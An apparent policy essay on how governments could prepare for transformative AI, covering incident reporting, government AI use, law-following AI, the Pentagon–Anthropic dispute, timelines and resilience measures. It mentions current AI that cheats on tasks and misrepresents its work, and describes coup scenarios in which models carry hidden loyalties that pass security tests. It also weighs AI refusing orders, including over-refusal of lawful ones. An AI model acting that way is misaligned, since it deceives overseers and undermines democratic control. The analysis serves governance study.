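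A plan helps only if the government hears about the problem. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate. Reporting rules need legislation from Congress, but agencies can decide on their own who will read the reports at night and on weekends.

### Using AI inside government

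Officials will also need to use AI to keep up with companies that use it for most of their work. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policy work, and cite Vaintrob's *The AI adoption gap* (2025), a paper on preparing the US government for advanced AI. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Civilian agencies would need AI just as much in an economic crisis or a pandemic.

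The main objection is that hasty adoption of AI would introduce errors that officials can't see. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 incident reports in a week, of which 200 are serious. Twenty officials who each read 40 reports a day would need 12.5 working days to finish. An AI system could sort the reports in hours, but if it missed 2% of the serious ones, it would wrongly reject four. If officials then checked 500 rejected reports at random, they would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the four.

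Agencies have good reason not to let AI discard reports, but they could still let it decide the order in which officials read them. Officials would then see nearly all the serious reports on the first day and eventually read the rest. Agencies can also test a system on old cases whose outcomes they know. All this takes time, which is the best argument for starting early. Officials who have never used AI at work are likely to adopt it anyway in an emergency, when they have the least time to learn where it fails.

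Dependence on suppliers is harder to avoid. On 12 June, customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to it in a single evening. A company could also use an agency's dependence to resist regulation, and its model might give biased advice about the company. Governments can reduce these risks by using at least two suppliers, running an open-weight model on their own machines as a backup, and never relying on a developer's model to investigate that developer. The backup would be some months behind the best models, which matters less for sorting reports than for finding flaws in new software. Agencies would also need to keep enough skilled staff to work without AI, which they could test by switching it off during some exercises.

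## How can checks on power be kept?

An agency that keeps enough staff to work without AI also keeps people who can refuse an order. As O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI*, an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Other workers could make a coup less profitable by resisting it. If AI did most of these people's work and obeyed whoever was in charge, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

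Replacing people with obedient machines makes a plot easier to keep secret, because fewer people could expose it. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. With 20 people, the chance is 82%. Real soldiers and officials watch one another and often wait to see who is winning, so a large plot is less fragile than the 1,000-person calculation suggests.

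Officials also fear prison and lawsuits, but an AI system would not. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who secretly withholds a prisoner's medicine as punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and deceived the medical staff to do the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant civil rights law covers only persons and some states are almost immune from lawsuits.

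### How a small group could seize power

In the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power in an established democracy. The simplest way would be for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.

The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its systems. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test and then join a coup. An intelligence explosion would make this easier, because AI would be building its own successors with few people watching. A loyalty planted once could spread to later models and to every agency that bought them.

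Exclusive access to the best models is also a danger, even if no one tampers with them. A few senior people could use a model the public had never seen to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems. Chan and colleagues add that these people could also use it to persuade key decision-makers.

These arguments are about what AI could make possible, and no past cases exist to test them against. The first two dangers also depend on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. Exclusive access could matter sooner, since companies already use their best models internally before releasing them.

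### Why the limits have to come first

A president today needs Congress for money, companies for AI models and officials to carry out orders. All of them can demand limits in return for their help. Once AI has replaced the officials and the government has its own copies of the models, these groups will have much less to withhold.

Political parties, like rival countries, should agree on limits before anyone knows who will win. Neither American party can be sure of winning the presidency in 2028, so each has a reason to stop the next president from commanding a personally loyal AI workforce. The current president could veto a law setting such limits, but Congress could attach the same limits to funding for government AI systems.

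A determined ruler might ignore the law, but would find it harder to get around limits that engineers had already trained into AI systems, because removing them would take skilled people who could refuse or report the order. This protection would weaken as AI took over this work.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their superiors tell them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". A henchman would obey the law only when getting caught would harm its master more than the crime would help. The law already bars people with certain convictions from some government jobs, and O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly bar AI systems that had not been shown to follow the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*,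 Hernandez Delgado (2025) says the main legal innovation is giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI less than it restrains officials. They were less sure how strictly AI should obey the law. People tolerate many laws, such as traffic rules, partly because nobody enforces them perfectly. Designers would also have to decide whether a system should follow a law's literal wording or its purpose.

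AI's legal reasoning has improved quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an exam is a poor test of how a system would handle an order that judges might disagree about.

Suppose a president orders the AI systems that manage federal records to combine the tax, medical and location data of everyone who attended a protest. Government lawyers have written that the order is constitutional, and no court has ruled on it. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI systems to reject such an interpretation. Systems that must accept it offer little protection against a president with compliant lawyers, but if they reject it, the people who trained them may in effect have overruled an elected president.

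AI systems could judge whether an order is lawful by predicting how a court would rule, assuming no bribes, hidden evidence or pardon. This fails for the many limits on the executive branch that never come before a court. It could also produce too many refusals. Suppose AI systems receive 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and judge 95% of each kind correctly. They would refuse 95 unlawful orders, but also 4,995 lawful ones.

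Outright refusal therefore suits only clear violations, such as an order to shoot peaceful protesters. For a doubtful order, the system could wait until a named official had signed it and accepted legal responsibility, and send a copy to inspectors who work for Congress. In the earlier protest example, this would give the official a chance to refuse and a court a chance to rule before the government combined the data. In a real emergency, an official could still sign within minutes. The protection is incomplete, because the president could promise the official a pardon.

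Courts would need limits as well. If every government system followed the latest ruling, one judge could change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving these disputes to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

### Public rules and equal access

Governments could publish the rules for their AI systems, including whose orders the systems take, what they refuse and who can change the rules. A legislative committee could review any parts that had to stay secret. Soldiers and officials would then know when a system was behaving improperly, and a president who wanted different rules would have to change them openly or break them.

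Publishing the rules an AI model is meant to follow would not reveal whether it was secretly loyal to someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Auditors would need to see the training data and the records of who changed a model, because a well-hidden loyalty might never show up in ordinary tests.

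Legislatures, courts, journalists and campaign groups will need good AI too, or they will struggle to check a government that produces documents and decisions faster than people can read them. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply its government models to all three branches of the US government, but the agreement was with the General Services Administration, a purchasing agency in the executive branch. When President Trump turned against Anthropic six months later, the agency suspended the company's models on its platform for federal agencies. Congress and the courts should have their own contracts, so that a president cannot cut off the tools they use to check the executive.

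Inside AI companies, the most useful rule would be that nobody, including the chief executive, may use a frontier model without leaving records that others can inspect. Companies could also require two people to approve any version of a model that lacks the usual safeguards. Employees who discovered secret use would need whistleblower protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies to share their best systems with several outside groups, which would make exclusive access harder to exploit. For models that could help make weapons, those groups would have to be small and vetted.

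### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government could use many of the same powers to stop a dangerous model and to punish a critic or favour a rival. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from a punishment.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not technically enforce these terms or see how the military used its models. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The facts of this dispute come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

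The Pentagon's position rested partly on a serious argument about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress but not software suppliers, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, or that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, the same danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

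Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A law-following AI would not have settled that disagreement, because it would have allowed any surveillance the law did not prohibit. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

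On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

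### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims. It found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", a term the court said did not describe Anthropic. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" on a possible contract.

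The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently under the other law. It refused to suspend the designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. This law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

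The courts disagreed largely because they were applying different laws, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But the two courts also read the government's motives differently. The appeals court saw a dispute over contract terms, partly because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since it appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

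Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, there is no reported decision. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies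 from using it.

### Powers that are harder to abuse

The appeals court's reading gives the government a very broad power. The National Law Review warns that officials could designate a software company merely because it can send updates or cut off customers who don't pay. They might also designate a company for training its models to refuse unlawful orders. Congress could prevent this by limiting designations to cases of deception or hostile acts, and by protecting safety restrictions that a supplier openly discloses. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

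Emergency powers over dangerous models need similar limits. The government's export-control action against Anthropic in June came while the two were still in court, so even a well-founded safety order would have looked suspicious. Winter and Bullock are right that governments should build regulatory powers early, but the office that judges a model's safety should be separate from the department that buys it. Officials should have to show a judge their evidence, in secret if necessary. A temporary stop order should cover the dangerous model but not the company's other business.

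These safeguards could slow the response to a real emergency. Letting officials act first and go to court within a few days would avoid most of the delay, but it would also give an abusive government a few days to do damage. That risk is tolerable for a temporary restriction on a model, but much less so for an order that could destroy a company.

### One AI project or several?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will prohibit private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock say he considers this both necessary and inevitable. A single project would end the race between American companies and leave fewer copies of the most capable models for spies to steal. Its managers could also slow down without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

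But a government project would give the people who already control the army and police exclusive access to the best AI. No competing developer could offer Congress a comparable model or notice if the project's systems behaved strangely. Officials could also classify evidence of abuse as a military secret.

Competition also adds risk, because more projects mean more leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of producing such a leader. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6%. Five projects are then safer than one only if competition cuts an attempt's chance of success to about a fifth of what it would be with a single project. That is plausible while the companies are a few months apart and can expose or resist one another, but much less plausible if one pulls years ahead in an intelligence explosion.

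Several projects under common security and safety rules therefore look like the better starting point, provided that outsiders can inspect the leading project and no company gets long exclusive use of a major advance. If a government did centralise development, Congress would need its own inspectors inside the project from the start, and no single official should control the models. A government can merge competing projects later if they prove too dangerous, but breaking up a single project would be much harder because the people running it could use the world's best AI to resist.

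## Which steps make sense whether transformative AI comes soon, late or never?

Starting with several AI projects leaves room to change course. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so governments also need to judge their other preparations by how they would turn out in very different futures.

Strictly, a no-regret step is worth its cost in every future, though people often use the term for any step that seems sensible under uncertainty. Modern systems for paying benefits come close to the strict definition, because an ordinary recession would justify them. A robust step does acceptably well in most futures but may cost slightly more than it returns in some. An office that tests AI models, for example, would have less to do if progress stopped, but the waste would be small. A hedge pays off in only one or two futures but is worthwhile because it costs little. One example is drafting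 an emergency law that Congress may never need.

A hedge that would be worth $1 billion in an intelligence explosion and nothing otherwise is worth buying for $10 million if the chance of an explosion is above 1%. At $500 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, and buying the hedge would be a bet that an explosion will happen.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sees essentially no downside to a well-run CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. He puts the cost at about $84 million a year. Under the same distinction, that makes CAISI a very good robust step but not quite a no-regret one, because its scarce experts could be doing something else. Watney also explains why drafting laws early is a good hedge. Major laws often pass in short bursts after a shock, as when the Soviet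 satellite Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is already available.

### Why one date is the wrong basis for a plan

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume many of them are wrong. Many well-informed people are also very uncertain.

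Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range was from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to a hundred years away.

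Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On these numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

These forecasts predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, so new ones would probably have earlier dates. That affects Ord's numbers more than his argument. The range should still be wide, because faster progress at one company doesn't show how much limited compute will slow research later.

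Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, or by waiting for experts to agree. A minister who picks the convenient date is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Experts probably won't agree until transformative AI is almost here.

### Making room for slow work

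Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake by neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising to a senior job in government.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best project takes five to ten years, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

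The argument is weaker on a shorter timeline, but it still holds. By Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that produced benefits only in January 2033 would have a 37% chance of finishing in time, so it would need to be at least 2.7 times as valuable as one that produced benefits immediately. Few projects meet that standard, but training a generation of inspectors might.

The world would also be different if transformative AI arrived later. Ord suggests that by 2035 China could have had 13 years under American export controls to build its own chip industry, and unemployment could be above 10%. He therefore advises against tailoring plans too closely to today's leaders and companies. Treaties that rely on controlling AI chips would be harder to enforce if many more factories could make the chips, but trained inspectors would keep more of their value.

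### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

Many people would concentrate on an early explosion even if they thought a late one more likely, because their work might do more good if it came early. Few people would have prepared for a sudden explosion, the stakes would be very high, and the world would look enough like today's to plan for. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sets out this argument but largely rejects it. Ord accepts part of it, as he thinks the shortage of people working on AI risk today sometimes matters more than the danger that a slow project will finish too late.

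To see how much extra weight this justifies, suppose there is a 20% chance of an early explosion and an 80% chance of a late one. Suppose also that spending four times as much on either does only twice as much good. If the same spending would do equal good in both cases, the best plan puts about 6% of the budget into preparing for the early one. That share rises to 50% if the spending would do four times as much good in the early case, and to 80% if it would do eight times as much.

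So the argument supports favouring short timelines, perhaps strongly, but not ignoring long ones. It also depends on a multiplier that nobody has measured. Forethought doubts that people would often be well placed to help in a sudden explosion, because they would have so little time. If early work mattered four times as much but had only half the chance of being finished, the multiplier would fall to two and the share to 20%.

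Most governments have done so little to prepare for an intelligence explosion in the next two years that even a small multiplier would justify doing more. Specialists who already spend most of their time on that possibility gain less from spending more.

### The order of arrival matters too

Two explosions could begin on the same date and need different preparations, depending on what AI had already changed. Forethought describes three paths:

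- In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough in research. Governments and companies look much as they do now, so the priorities are automating safety research and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown.
- In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up many industries. People learn to manage AI agents by trial and error, but large numbers lose their jobs, and different parties may be in power by the time the explosion begins.
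- In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions. It could help governments understand the danger and cooperate, or it could mislead them on a large scale.

Forethought thinks people give the silent path too much attention because it is the easiest to imagine. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and AI systems in 2025 already seemed close to causing major changes. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Automation rose quickly inside Anthropic while American employment showed no widespread losses, which fits the silent path. But AI-enabled cyber attacks had become a public problem by November, so AI was already affecting the wider world.

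Governments can influence the order as well as predict it, for example by funding tools that help officials check evidence or negotiate, so that they arrive before AI can automate all research. Forethought says that knowing the order would guide action at least as much as knowing the date. This is convincing for economic policy, since income support is urgent in a turbocharged economy but could come later on the silent path. The order matters less for protecting model weights, which is important on all three paths.

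### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026), published in September, applies similar reasoning to national strategy. It describes seven strategies the United States could adopt, each of which depends on assumptions that nobody can yet confirm. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists five uncertainties that decide between them:

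- How close is AI to being so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits?
- Can people and advanced AI coexist stably?
- Can countries agree to restrain development?
- Can one country gain a decisive lead?
- Can technology controls suppress a rival's AI programme?

The last column of this table applies those questions to each strategy.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would need to be true |
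|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals | A decisive lead is possible, and the country can keep it |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Coexistence and cooperation are both possible |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents | Coexistence is possible, and danger is not too close |
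| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | Danger is close, and countries can agree on restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Danger is close, and suppression works |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements | Prevention has failed, and coexistence is impossible |
| Acceleration | Rely on competition to make AI safe | Slowing AI is more dangerous than building it |

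RAND would not commit to any of these strategies yet, because choosing too early or too late could close off the others. Under its alternative, "Freedom of Action", the United States would build abilities that several strategies need. It would invest in AI safety, monitor frontier AI development at home and abroad, and develop ways to verify agreements. It would also modernise its security agencies and write emergency plans.

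Clark concludes that preparing will take a lot of money, but that some of the main items are affordable. A year of funding for CAISI, respirators for essential workers and the initial verification hardware would together cost under $11 billion, about 0.2% of annual federal spending excluding defence and interest. Skilled people and the attention of Congress will be harder to find.

Clark, whose own company is developing advanced AI, thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it with upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government had restricted models from two companies in June, though it improvised both interventions.

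### Is keeping options open a decision to continue?

While a government studies its options, companies keep training more capable models, and some of those options get worse. If a dangerous training run needs 9,000 chips today and software efficiency keeps tripling each year, the same run would need only 1,000 chips in two years, which would be much easier to hide from inspectors. A moratorium would therefore become harder to enforce, even if the government had never decided against one.

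Some options also conflict, so no government can keep all seven strategies equally available. Restricting China's access to chips helps keep Dominance possible but makes Co-Development harder to negotiate. Preparing to destroy foreign data centres would make Deterrence more credible, but it would give other countries a reason to hide theirs from the inspectors that a moratorium needs.

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" has much in common with RAND's approach. They acknowledge that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had appeared. Bullock adds that even people who want strict rules now should prefer the strategy to the status quo.

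That is reasonable as long as the government doesn't use preparation as an excuse for never deciding. It could reduce this danger by estimating when each option will close and reviewing the most urgent ones every few months. If inspectors expected a moratorium to become unenforceable in 2029, for example, the president and Congress would need to decide before then whether to impose one. Christiano's case for slowing down now is strongest if several important options are about to close.

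### What sceptics of an explosion accept

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on their work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades. In their original essay of the same title (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and further research might show this. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Unlike the risk of nuclear war, the asteroid risk could be resolved by better measurements.

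Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policies based on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base the estimates on. This is a good objection to treating any single estimate as a fact, but a weaker one to break-even calculations, which work out how likely an intelligence explosion would need to be for a measure to be worthwhile. People who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 50% can still agree to support a measure that is worthwhile even at 1%.

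"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policymakers can't simply compromise between treating AI as a normal technology and preparing for superintelligence, because some measures that help in one future do harm in the other. Limiting who can build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, those limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave many products with the same weaknesses. Releasing open models would spread defensive tools and encourage competition, but it could also release a system that nobody can control.

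Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep working. They describe three groups of "no regret" measures. The first protects the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and capacity through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and defences against known dangers. For now, they would also cautiously promote competition and open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

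Sceptics of an intelligence explosion support many of the same measures as people who fear one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defences against ordinary bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, also work against AI-enabled attacks. They expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, which was probably too optimistic, because Anthropic's Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people repaired them.

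A later post on the AI as Normal Technology website warns people not to change their view of AI's future because of one product, as some did after the disappointing release of GPT-5. The same caution should apply to one impressive model. But the evidence for faster AI research in 2026 came from several models and from records of daily work, so sceptics should give it more weight than a single launch.

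The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument but says their policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that letting defences fall behind is even more dangerous if AI is abnormal. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy. It says that doing nothing about social media and waiting to see what happens with AI have both failed to strengthen society. In a separate paper, RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe. In milder futures, resilience might mainly protect profit margins and competitive positions.

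In an intelligence explosion, resilience measures such as respirators and backup power could help people survive an attack, but they wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence safe or give researchers more time. A government that adopted only the measures sceptics support would be better prepared for most futures but still badly exposed in the worst one.

### Nine measures in four futures

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares whole strategies by how soon advanced AI arrives and how difficult alignment is. The table below compares individual measures in a similar way. The ratings are the author's judgement, based on the lead times and costs in earlier sections, and assume that governments start work in early 2027.

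In the first future, an intelligence explosion begins within two years, and in the second, within ten. "Ready" means the measure would probably be working by then, and "partly" means only some of it would be. "Slow progress" means AI keeps improving for decades without an explosion, and "plateau" means it improves little beyond today's models.

| Measure | Explosion within two years | Explosion within ten years | Slow progress | Plateau | Cost if there is no explosion | Can a government undo it? |
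|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research, with whistleblower protection | Ready | Ready | Useful | Little use | Some paperwork for a few companies | Easily, especially with an expiry date |
| A permanent testing office | Partly | Ready | Useful | Some use | About $84 million a year | Yes, but rebuilding the staff would take years |
| The highest level of security for model weights | Partly | Ready | Useful | Some use | Slower research and expensive equipment | Mostly, though companies can't recover the money |
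| Equipment to verify a treaty | Partly | Ready | Some use | Little use | Research costs, and up to $10 billion if governments install it | Yes, until a treaty depends on it |
| Respirators for essential workers | Ready | Ready, with replacements | Useful | Useful | About $800 million, less their value in a natural pandemic | No need, since they do no lasting harm |
| Cleaner air in most buildings | Too late, except in priority sites | Partly | Useful | Useful | High, but with health benefits | Slowly, as owners replace equipment |
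| Modern benefit payments | Partly | Ready | Useful | Useful | Little, because recessions need them too | Little reason to |
| A ban on government AI that carries out clearly illegal orders | Partly | Ready | Useful | Useful | Testing, and some lawful orders wrongly refused | Too easily, if one party controls the government |
| A 90-day wait before new models can help build the next generation | Ready | Ready | Harmful | Little effect | Delayed benefits and a smaller lead over rivals | The rule, yes; the lost lead, perhaps not |

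Respirators and modern payment systems come closest to being no-regret steps. Cleaner air may belong with them in the long run, but it would do little in a two-year intelligence explosion. Reporting rules and the testing office are robust because they cost little even if AI advances less than expected. Research on verification is a hedge. Installing verification equipment everywhere before any country had agreed to use it would be a much more expensive bet.

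The ratings for an explosion within two years are the least certain. Even a short delay in developing verification equipment could change the rating from "partly" to "too late". The testing office has a head start because CAISI already exists, but hiring could still take longer than two years. The highest level of security depends on new hardware, and no government can be sure when it will work.

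An intelligence explosion inside AI companies might not affect everyone else immediately. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies would still have to redesign their work and people would have to decide when to trust the new systems. This delay could leave more time to finish modern payment systems than the table suggests. It would help much less with security, because a thief could copy a model before most people had heard of it.

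The 90-day wait would have little effect if AI progress plateaued, because few new models would be capable enough to trigger it. If progress were slow, it would keep delaying useful work even though there was no explosion to prevent. If the United States imposed it alone, each delay could use up between a quarter and half of the lead over China that Amodei estimates. Congress could avoid most of these problems by making the rule an if-then commitment that takes effect only when inspectors confirm that automated research has reached an agreed level. It could then adopt the rule without assuming that an explosion is close.
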